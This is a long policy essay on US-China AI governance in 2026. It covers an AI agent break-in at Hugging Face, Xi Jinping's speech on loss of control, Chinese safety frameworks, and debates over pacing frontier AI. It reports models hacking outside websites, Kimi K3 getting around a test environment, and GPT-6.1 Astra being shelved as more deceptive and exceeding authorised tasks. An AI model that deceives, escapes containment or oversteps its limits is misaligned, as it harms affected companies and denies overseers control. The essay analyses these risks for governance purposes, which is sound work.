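Other coverage was more patriotic. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. So the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", and state-run accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags saying that OpenAI had lost control and that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for help.

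This story is partly true. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said that GLM-5.2 helped the company contain the attack very quickly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both investigations closely, found no evidence that open models provided any significant defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 to work out afterwards what had happened. Even this use supports the case for open-weight models, since a defender can run them without anyone else's permission. But it does not show that Chinese models are safer, and an agent running on an open-weight model would be harder to recall if it escaped.

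Chinese security specialists were more interested in how the agents had behaved. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, said agents do not need to be brilliant because they never tire and can fail ten thousand times before they succeed once. He wanted strict limits on their running time, computing power and network access, with circuit-breakers to stop them as soon as something looks wrong. He also rejected the idea that the main lesson was that Chinese models are superior. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat. American experts were giving much the same advice.

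Little policy followed at first. Xi Jinping gave a speech on AI the same month, but ChinaTalk found no sense of urgency in Beijing about cyber threats from AI. The attack, by an American model on an American company, did not make AI safety a domestic priority in China. Kyle Chan has argued that China will not take meaningful action on AI safety until it sees it as one, as happened earlier with climate policy.

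### Shared danger or a point against the rival

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state television commentary channel that observers regard as a reliable guide to Beijing's views, published a long essay attacking Anthropic. The channel accused the company of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue, and complained that Washington treated cheap, open Chinese models as threats. It did not deny that AI could be dangerous, but it objected to letting an American company decide which dangers counted and called for a scientific definition of AI safety that both countries could accept.

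Trump and Chinese state media both invoked the rival country when discussing the incident. Trump cited China as a reason to be careful about controls. Chinese state media presented the event partly as a technical problem for everyone and partly as proof of American recklessness. Chinese readers did not always see Trump's remarks about China. The news portal Ifeng, in *特朗普回应OpenAI模型失控* (2026) ("Trump responds to OpenAI model losing control"), left them out but reported his comment about controls and his reluctance to restrict developers.

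In the illustrative game, evidence of danger makes restraint easier only if it convinces both governments. Chinese officials could blame this break-in on American carelessness, and American officials who believe China has no controls will not expect it to slow down with them. But specialists in both countries had reached similar conclusions about how to contain AI agents, and either country could adopt those measures without weakening its position in the race.

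## Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech and the Chinese leadership's reasons to act

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a call to keep AI "always under human control". He cannot have been reacting to OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not discover until three days later that its models were responsible. Chinese regulators had been writing about loss of control for two years, though they did not always mean a model escaping from its developer. Xi had several other reasons to talk about control.

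### What was new in the speech

Xi spent most of his address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), on economic growth and sharing AI with developing countries. In his passage on risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end he said it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies highlighted Xi's phrase "loss of control" in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Officials have wanted AI to be "controllable" for years, but they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" is more specific, and Arcesati knows of no earlier case of Xi using it about AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of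 the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted how prominently Xi placed safety, which Chinese leaders used to mention in passing or leave to the end of a speech.

Xi had raised the subject in January, at a closed study session on "future industries" for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. Xi (2026), in *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Forward-looking planning and development of future industries"), told them to prepare for new kinds of risk, including technology getting out of control, ethical failures and the misuse of data. He did not single out AI. The official report issued at the time, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, mentions only "related risks". The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the full text only months later.

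The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official summary of the July speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), also leaves out the sentence on loss of control, though state media published the full speech the same day. The officials who wrote these two summaries evidently did not think loss of control was the main point.

### What Chinese officials mean by loss of control

Xi asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. Chinese regulators already used these terms. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model that behaves unpredictably because of flaws in its training. Application risks come from how people use it. Secondary risks are its wider effects on society, such as unemployment.

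Arcesati thinks Xi's reference to inherent risks may show concern about flaws in the design of models, which could include misalignment. But the official risk categories are a poor guide to whether he meant misalignment. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the first version of the framework, from 2024, classed AI escaping human control as a secondary risk, along with job losses and data centres' electricity use. An official who had learned the terms from that version would have associated runaway AI with "secondary" risks rather than "inherent" ones.

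Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control" either, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). In ordinary Chinese, the term can mean that a machine does not work as people intend, or that people have lost the ability to manage it. A delivery robot that keeps turning left is out of control in the first sense even if anyone can switch it off. Western safety researchers usually mean the second. When Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, they listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which sounds more like the first sense.

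Vocabulary causes similar confusion over recursive self-improvement. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that Chinese researchers are further along than many Westerners realise, partly because they describe the work in different terms, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

Party theorists also use a much broader idea of control, which concerns human judgement more than the behaviour of machines. In *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"), published under a pen name in Qiushi two days before the speech, Wen (2026) worries that people will give up thinking for themselves, that algorithms will decide who gets information and opportunities, and that workers will become appendages of the machines. Wen cites Marx and Confucius and recommends ethics reviews, corporate accountability and public education, none of which would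 do much against an AI agent that is trying to avoid its monitors. Arcesati took an essay in the same journal that week as a sign that the Party leans towards this broader view.

Even so, people close to the government understand misalignment and have warned about it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it had a reason to choose the most alarmed statements, but some are hard to read as anything but warnings. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's own AI safety institute, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button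 at critical moments". The Chinese leadership has therefore had access to such warnings for years, though it is unclear from Xi's speech whether he believes them.

### Party rule and public order

The Party has always wanted to control what AI models tell people. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and block content that incites subversion, and the Jamestown Foundation describes information control as a core design requirement of the Chinese system. This gives officials a strong motive to supervise AI companies, but their supervision may not address the risk of losing control, because a model that refuses every question about Tiananmen Square can still break out of a test environment.

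Unemployment is a newer worry. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes small surveys in which influential members of China's AI policy community ranked the effect on jobs sixth of seven risks in early 2024 and second in early 2026. Sheehan compares the exercise to a focus group, so the exact ranks mean little, but the change is large. The public seems more relaxed. The magazine Asterisk cites Stanford researchers' finding that over 85 percent of Chinese respondents and under 45 percent of Americans think AI does more good than harm. It adds that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that their optimism may be hard to distinguish from fear of being left behind.

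Fear of unrest over jobs is a reason to slow the spread of AI through offices and factories, but not to delay a dangerous model that few people use. Concern for stability is more relevant to loss of control because the Party does not tolerate rival centres of power, and an AI that nobody can command would be one. Thorbecke thinks Xi's interest in order makes cooperation with Washington possible, but that the opportunity is shrinking. Fear of a rival power, however, gives leaders a reason to act only if they think such an AI is possible.

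### American accidents and American hacking tools

An accident in an American laboratory could harm China even if Chinese developers made no mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have attacked a company in Hangzhou if it had held what they were searching for. Beijing cannot remove this danger by restraining Chinese developers. It can only protect its own networks and try to persuade Washington to be more careful, so fear of such an accident favours diplomacy over domestic rules.

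There is little sign so far that fear of an American accident has moved Chinese leaders. Some people in the industry have drawn the opposite lesson from the American debate. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were discussing. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel it too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

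That view became harder to defend once a Chinese model misbehaved in a similar way. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around a testing environment of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

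Chinese officials have been much blunter about deliberate attacks. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that officials had at first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for denying technology to China. By May they had begun to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from Chinese users, leaving China's telecommunications and logistics exposed. A month later the Trump administration blocked all foreigners from using Mythos 5.

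Lee thinks this gives Beijing an incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication. It also gives Beijing at least as good a reason to build Chinese models that can find the same flaws. Paul Triolo, in the same forum, suggested that Washington consider extending some protection to China for purely defensive uses. That would weaken the case for catching up, but after the June export controls few Chinese planners would want to depend on American protection.

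### Growth, chips and influence abroad

Xi wants AI used throughout the economy, under a programme called AI Plus. In Shanghai he put the value of the core "smart economy" industries at a trillion yuan or more. Economic growth is partly a reason to control AI, because factories and hospitals will not hand work to agents they cannot trust. But control also takes money and time. TC260's safety framework calls promoting AI innovation the foremost task. Lee expects Beijing to write rules for agents while speeding up their deployment, because it sees agents as a chance to leap ahead.

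American chip controls push Chinese leaders to favour fast AI development. Asia Society's *China 5* describes a forum in Beijing in January where one speaker called the gap with America a game of "rich versus poor". American companies have enough compute to use huge amounts of it on risky research, while Chinese companies need much of theirs to keep existing products running. A country this short of compute has little to spare for safety work and is unlikely to volunteer to slow down.

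Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has moved in cycles since 2017. Leaders favour growth when they feel behind or the economy is weak, and reassert control over companies when they feel strong. Lu sees the same pattern in the 2026 speech. Officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a remote problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to discuss it seriously as those models approached the frontier.

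If this is right, export controls that keep China behind also keep its government less interested in safety. American supporters of the controls seldom consider this drawback. However, the evidence covers only a few years of policy, and the models became more dangerous over the same period, which would have worried officials wherever China stood in the race.

Influence in the developing world is another reason for China's leaders to speak about control. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. Lu argues that a country cannot lead on AI unless it takes up the safety concerns others share. But most developing countries have no frontier developer to restrain, and their governments want access to AI more than limits on it. Johanna Costigan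 of DigiChina thinks China's offer to protect them from exclusion is significant. A speech about keeping AI under control may improve China's reputation with them whether or not China ever delays a model.

### The tools Beijing has

Chinese documents have become more specific about loss of control each year, as The Straits Times and the latest framework show.

| Date | Document | What it contains on loss of control |
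|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
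| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend; a separate appendix deals with the risks of agents |

An expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website said the 2025 principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. The 2026 framework takes up the questions Xi posed in Shanghai, such as how people can get along with thinking machines. Its drafters wrote that models are starting to improve themselves recursively, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. This warning is very close to what worries Western researchers, and much clearer than anything in the speech.

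But no company breaks the law by ignoring the framework. 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!") reports a state television interview in which a law professor called it guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick. Such guidance can matter a good deal in China, where a company that annoys its regulator risks far more than a fine. The Communist Party's informal power over firms is probably its most effective tool, but officials can use it only against dangers they know about. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and do not require independent monitors inside the companies. Lu describes the current demands on foundation models, the general models that applications run on, as modest.

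Courts and lawmakers may add firmer duties. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports guidance from the Supreme People's Court on generative AI software. Under it, people who are harmed must also show that the provider was at fault, but developers and providers of more autonomous systems owe a higher duty of care. The foreign ministry's senior AI official said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, see Chinese, European and American state rules converging on frontier safety policies, which are developers' advance plans for handling catastrophic risks. If that continues, China and the United States could end up with similar rules without negotiating them.

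China can seek influence abroad through the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the previous year's conference, according to Geopolitechs. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement the day before Xi spoke, the German broadcaster DW reported. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 12 Asian and 10 African countries.

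Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China regards WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier, similar attempts, but wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success. For now, WAICO can do little about loss of control. The United States has not joined, and Xi said the organisation was for development and governance, without mentioning any power to inspect laboratories.

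### Open models and the promise of control

Xi called for AI to stay under human control and, in the same speech, encouraged developers to publish their models openly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference. The Chinese government cannot recall an open-weight model like Kimi K3, and users abroad can remove its safeguards.

Chinese regulators know about the problem. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the abuse of open models in the second version of the safety framework, as well as concern about loss of control. The third version prohibits certain ways of downloading and using these models. The prohibitions may restrain a Chinese bank, but they will not restrain a criminal in another country or an agent that has copied the model to a rented computer.

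Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 supports a reasonable safety argument for open models, but Schaefer puts more weight on commercial and diplomatic advantage. The popularity of cheap Chinese models gives Beijing what she calls a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Restrictions would reduce that influence and disappoint the developing countries Xi was courting in Shanghai.

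So a government serious about keeping AI under control would have to act before a model is published. Officials could test each model for its ability to escape confinement or copy itself, and forbid developers to release the parameters of any that proved too capable. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. She also thinks companies may close their best models anyway, because training is becoming expensive and closed models earn more. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models, but she could not tell whether officials feared misalignment or the loss of valuable know-how. Either way, fewer dangerous models would be released with no way to recall them. But the motive would matter for an agreement with Washington, because a government concerned only with trade secrets would not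 object to an equally dangerous closed model.

### Racing for the frontier or spreading AI through the economy

American analysts disagree about how much China wants to build the most capable AI. Kyle Chan holds that Chinese policymakers care mainly about putting AI to use, but Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence is a top priority for the Party. On the latter account, frontier breakthroughs and wide use are inseparable. Breakthroughs give the state sovereign control of the technology, and wide use gives it commercial value and political legitimacy.

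Chinese official texts give mixed evidence on whether the leadership is prioritising general intelligence. In the January speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi (2026) listed quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, AI-driven robots and 6G as the main targets for the next five years. He did not list general intelligence, but he wanted China to seize the "commanding heights" of technology and to take extraordinary measures against the "chokepoints" that hold it back. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes a Chinese policy text that encourages work on agents and robots and, in the same sentence, the exploration of paths towards general intelligence.

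The government's handling of chips is better evidence. By May 2026 Washington had approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese AI companies, which badly wanted them. Beijing held up the purchases because security officials feared that the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology and hurt its own chipmakers. If Chinese leaders expected the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the world, they would surely have let their companies buy every chip they could get. The delay suggests that they are preparing for a long competition in which self-reliance matters more than gaining a few months at the frontier of AI.

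The same leaders might quickly lose their patience if they became convinced that self-improving AI was close, and the September framework already treats that possibility as serious. The distinction between racing to build advanced AI and using AI in the economy may also matter less than it seems. An agent that can run a factory without supervision needs many of the abilities of a frontier model, so a government that cares only about productivity will still support companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

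China's aims affect which limits Beijing could accept. If it mostly wants AI to be widely used, a cap on the largest training runs would do it little harm, since few Chinese companies have the compute for them. Restrictions on agents or open models would do much more harm.

### Distrust of limits proposed by a stronger rival

Even a limit that required little sacrifice from China might fail if the United States proposed it. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese security policy at the Carnegie Endowment, is among those who argue that Chinese strategists distrust limits proposed by a stronger rival. A freeze keeps the stronger side ahead because the weaker side gives up its chance to overtake. Inspections reveal the weaker side's weaknesses. The stronger side can also leave the agreement later at less risk than the weaker side.

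China's nuclear history fits this argument. Beijing denounced the 1963 test ban treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and exploded its first bomb the following year. It signed a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996, once its leaders had the weapons they thought they needed and shortly after it finished a series of its own tests.

Chinese officials voice similar suspicions when they talk about AI. In Shanghai, right after calling for AI to stay under human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American export controls. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". The first Chinese reaction to Mythos was likewise to treat it as a pretext for shutting China out.

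Chinese officials can distrust the American companies that warn about AI and still think the danger is real. In September they published their own warning about self-accelerating AI, in both Chinese and English, while attacking American companies for saying something similar. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that everyone ignores, and offered to discuss strict rules within the United Nations. Xi had also joined the 2024 pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, which burdened both sides about equally.

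The suspicion may also be an excuse, since a government that does not want to slow its companies can always blame American motives. The nuclear precedent suggests one way to check. If the distrust comes from weakness, Chinese leaders should become more willing to accept limits as their models catch up, which Lu thinks has begun to happen, but if it is an excuse, they will find new objections.

American policy makes it hard to run that test. Washington restricts chip exports to keep China behind, so a Chinese strategist could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for restraint has the same purpose. For an offer to be convincing, the United States would have to make a sacrifice that Beijing could see.

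## The call to pace AI development, and the answer that China will not pause

Eleven days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, employees of the leading American AI companies asked Washington to prepare for a slowdown that would include other countries. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

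### What the letter asks for

The signers write that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Companies and governments may need "the option to buy time". But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has yet worked out how they could all slow down together. So the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

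It is unclear how close the companies are to automating research. In September, OpenAI published figures on its own progress. According to Fortune (2026), people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning.

The letter does not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause. The Center for American Progress points out that the letter also leaves the pacing mechanisms undefined. The letter does not specify when to slow down, by how much, or who would decide.

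These gaps matter for any agreement with China because a cap on compute or a ban on open-weight models would hurt one country much more than the other. The vague wording probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign, but it left officials in Washington with nothing specific to propose to Beijing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But both companies wanted others to slow down with them. In June, two senior Anthropic employees had proposed a way to slow or pause frontier development, on condition that companies could verify that their global rivals had stopped. Otherwise, they argued, the "least cautious" developers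 would catch up (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI called for an international organisation with the power to coordinate a slowdown, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.

Anthropic once promised to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the company dropped that commitment on the grounds that some promises make sense only if competitors match them. After the July incidents, in which models from both Anthropic and OpenAI hacked outside websites, the two companies temporarily stopped training their new models. They largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause.

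Critics immediately objected that AI companies were asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief. The signers answer that a company that stops alone loses ground without making the world much safer. The failure of an earlier appeal supports their argument. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Lawfare's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

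Still, the companies could have done more without waiting for Washington. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted them to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily. A 4 September letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on them to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. Two days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026).

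### Testing Bessent's argument

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. If China pulled away from the United States on AI, he added, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

The letter's signers wanted tools for a future slowdown that would include China, which is not what Bessent was rejecting. But many people in Washington use his argument against any slowdown. His argument depends on three premises: that Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped, that they could then catch up, and that coming second would be worse for the United States than the extra risk of going fast.

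The first premise is very likely true if America pauses alone. Chinese leaders want AI throughout their economy whether or not they are racing towards general intelligence, and a pause by their competitors would give them no reason to stop. Amodei himself had argued earlier that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic countries stopped.

There is much less evidence about a joint pause, because Washington had not proposed one. In late August the Chinese state television channel that criticised Anthropic also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of AI capabilities that could do serious harm. That is far from an offer to slow down, but the evidence does not support a flat statement that the Chinese "won't pause". The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent based his comment on the idea that China would not cooperate, so Chinese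 cooperation might change his mind.

American statements also affect what China does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

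The length of an American pause would largely determine whether Chinese developers could catch up. In April Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. The US government's testing centre estimated that one leading Chinese model was about eight months behind. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a three-month American pause would reduce the lead to five months on the testing centre's estimate and to zero on Bessent's lowest. A year-long pause would eliminate the lead on any of these estimates.

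A pause might also slow any Chinese developers that learn from American models through distillation. Bessent threatened sanctions over the practice in July (Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026)). These developers could still catch up with American companies by using the models already on the market, but would find it harder to overtake them. Their shortage of compute would hold them back most in the automated research that worried the letter's signers.

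Bessent offered no evidence for the third premise, which is the hardest to test. As an invented example, suppose that a six-month slowdown raises the chance of China taking the lead by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be human extinction, and that America could recover from second place, would slow down, but someone who expects permanent Chinese domination might not.

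Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" in effect treats a Chinese lead as comparable to extinction. But James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind, and the Chinese government has remained secure despite being months behind for years. Bessent's supporters can reply that self-improving AI would make future leads far more valuable than past ones. But it would also make a loss of control more likely, so it is a reason to worry more about both a Chinese lead and extinction.

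The best argument for Bessent's position is about bargaining more than survival. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he told CNBC in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. An American pause would give up that lead before getting anything in return. China could also cheat on a pause more easily. American companies face journalists, courts and employees who publicly resign, while a Chinese ministry could continue a secret project with much less risk of exposure. These are good reasons to refuse a pause without verification, but also to develop verification, as the letter asked.

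A lead can also give a country time to be careful. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed extending the American lead to give the government more time to manage the risks of automated AI research, while keeping international cooperation possible (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 468*). The institute accepts much of Bessent's case about China but reaches a different conclusion about speed. A president who followed its plan would at some point have to give up part of the lead to work on safety.

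### Who spread the argument in Washington

American officials began to fear losing an AI race in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology executives soon appealed to that fear when dealing with the government. Transformer reports that Altman told US intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

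Defence contractors had more direct reasons to stress the threat. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir lobbied for more military spending on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in those years.

Under President Biden, many people who took the risks of AI seriously also came to see its development as a race with China. They expected that the first country to build general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage, and they wanted to deny China the chips needed to build it. Amodei was among the most prominent supporters of tighter export controls. Some of the research groups that influenced the policy received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, since renamed, also funds Transformer.

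Trump's advisers used the same idea to argue against regulation. After DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's head of AI policy, argued that this proved Trump right to cancel Biden's rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already used the argument in California, where it paid for a website warning that a state safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every request, including one for looser copyright rules.

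The race has therefore served as a reason both for restricting chip sales and for removing restrictions on AI companies. Nvidia gains from a third version of the argument, in which America wins by selling American chips everywhere, including to China. Politicians also gain from talking about the race, because hostility to China is one of the few positions that unite the two parties. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done if they attach the word China to it.

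A claim can be true even if someone profits from it. China does want to lead in AI, its models are close behind American ones, and its government could use them for repression and war. Many people who warn about China believe what they are saying. The history does more to explain why the claim gets so little scrutiny in Washington than to show that it is false. Officials hear it from companies that want contracts, companies that want fewer rules, and safety advocates who want export controls, and few of these groups have a reason to check how much of it is true.

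### Companies that "can stop any time"

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter. He wrote that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called on companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and on democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

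Sacks, who had already left his White House post, replied the next day that companies with frightening models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting rules that would hobble newer competitors, and pointed out that they could owe huge damages if their products enabled a cyberattack. Bessent also said on 17 September that AI companies could "stop any time" (KTRH, *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"*, 2026). He later refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for them (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

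This advice is hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim to Breitbart nine days earlier that a national pause was impossible. If every leading American company followed the advice, the result would be a national pause. The two statements are compatible only if he expected few companies to stop, or none to stop for long.

OpenAI soon held back a model without a law or order requiring it to, and without any promise from China. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

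The delay did OpenAI little harm. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *AI #195* (November 2026). By 17 November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* rated it roughly level with Anthropic's newest model, which had set a record eight days earlier. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

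So competition did not stop a company from holding back a model with serious faults. But OpenAI skipped one release and kept developing, which is much easier than slowing research across the whole company. It also had a commercial reason for caution, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A model that behaved well for customers but sped up dangerous research would give a company far less reason to stop. A successor's better test results might mean that OpenAI had removed the deceptive tendency, or that the newer model hid it better.

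Companies that slow down together also face a legal problem. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The subscribers claim that the executives' public support for slower development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). If rival companies agree to delay better products, customers pay the same for worse ones.

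The subscribers have a difficult case to prove. American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain competition, but it generally lets a company decide for itself after hearing what competitors plan to do. The executives' statements look more like the start of a public debate than a contract. An actual pacing agreement would be at much greater legal risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a rather similar argument.

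Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can share test methods at little legal risk, but jointly limiting training would be much riskier. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They had some reason for caution, since a broad exemption could let the largest companies divide up the market in the name of safety.

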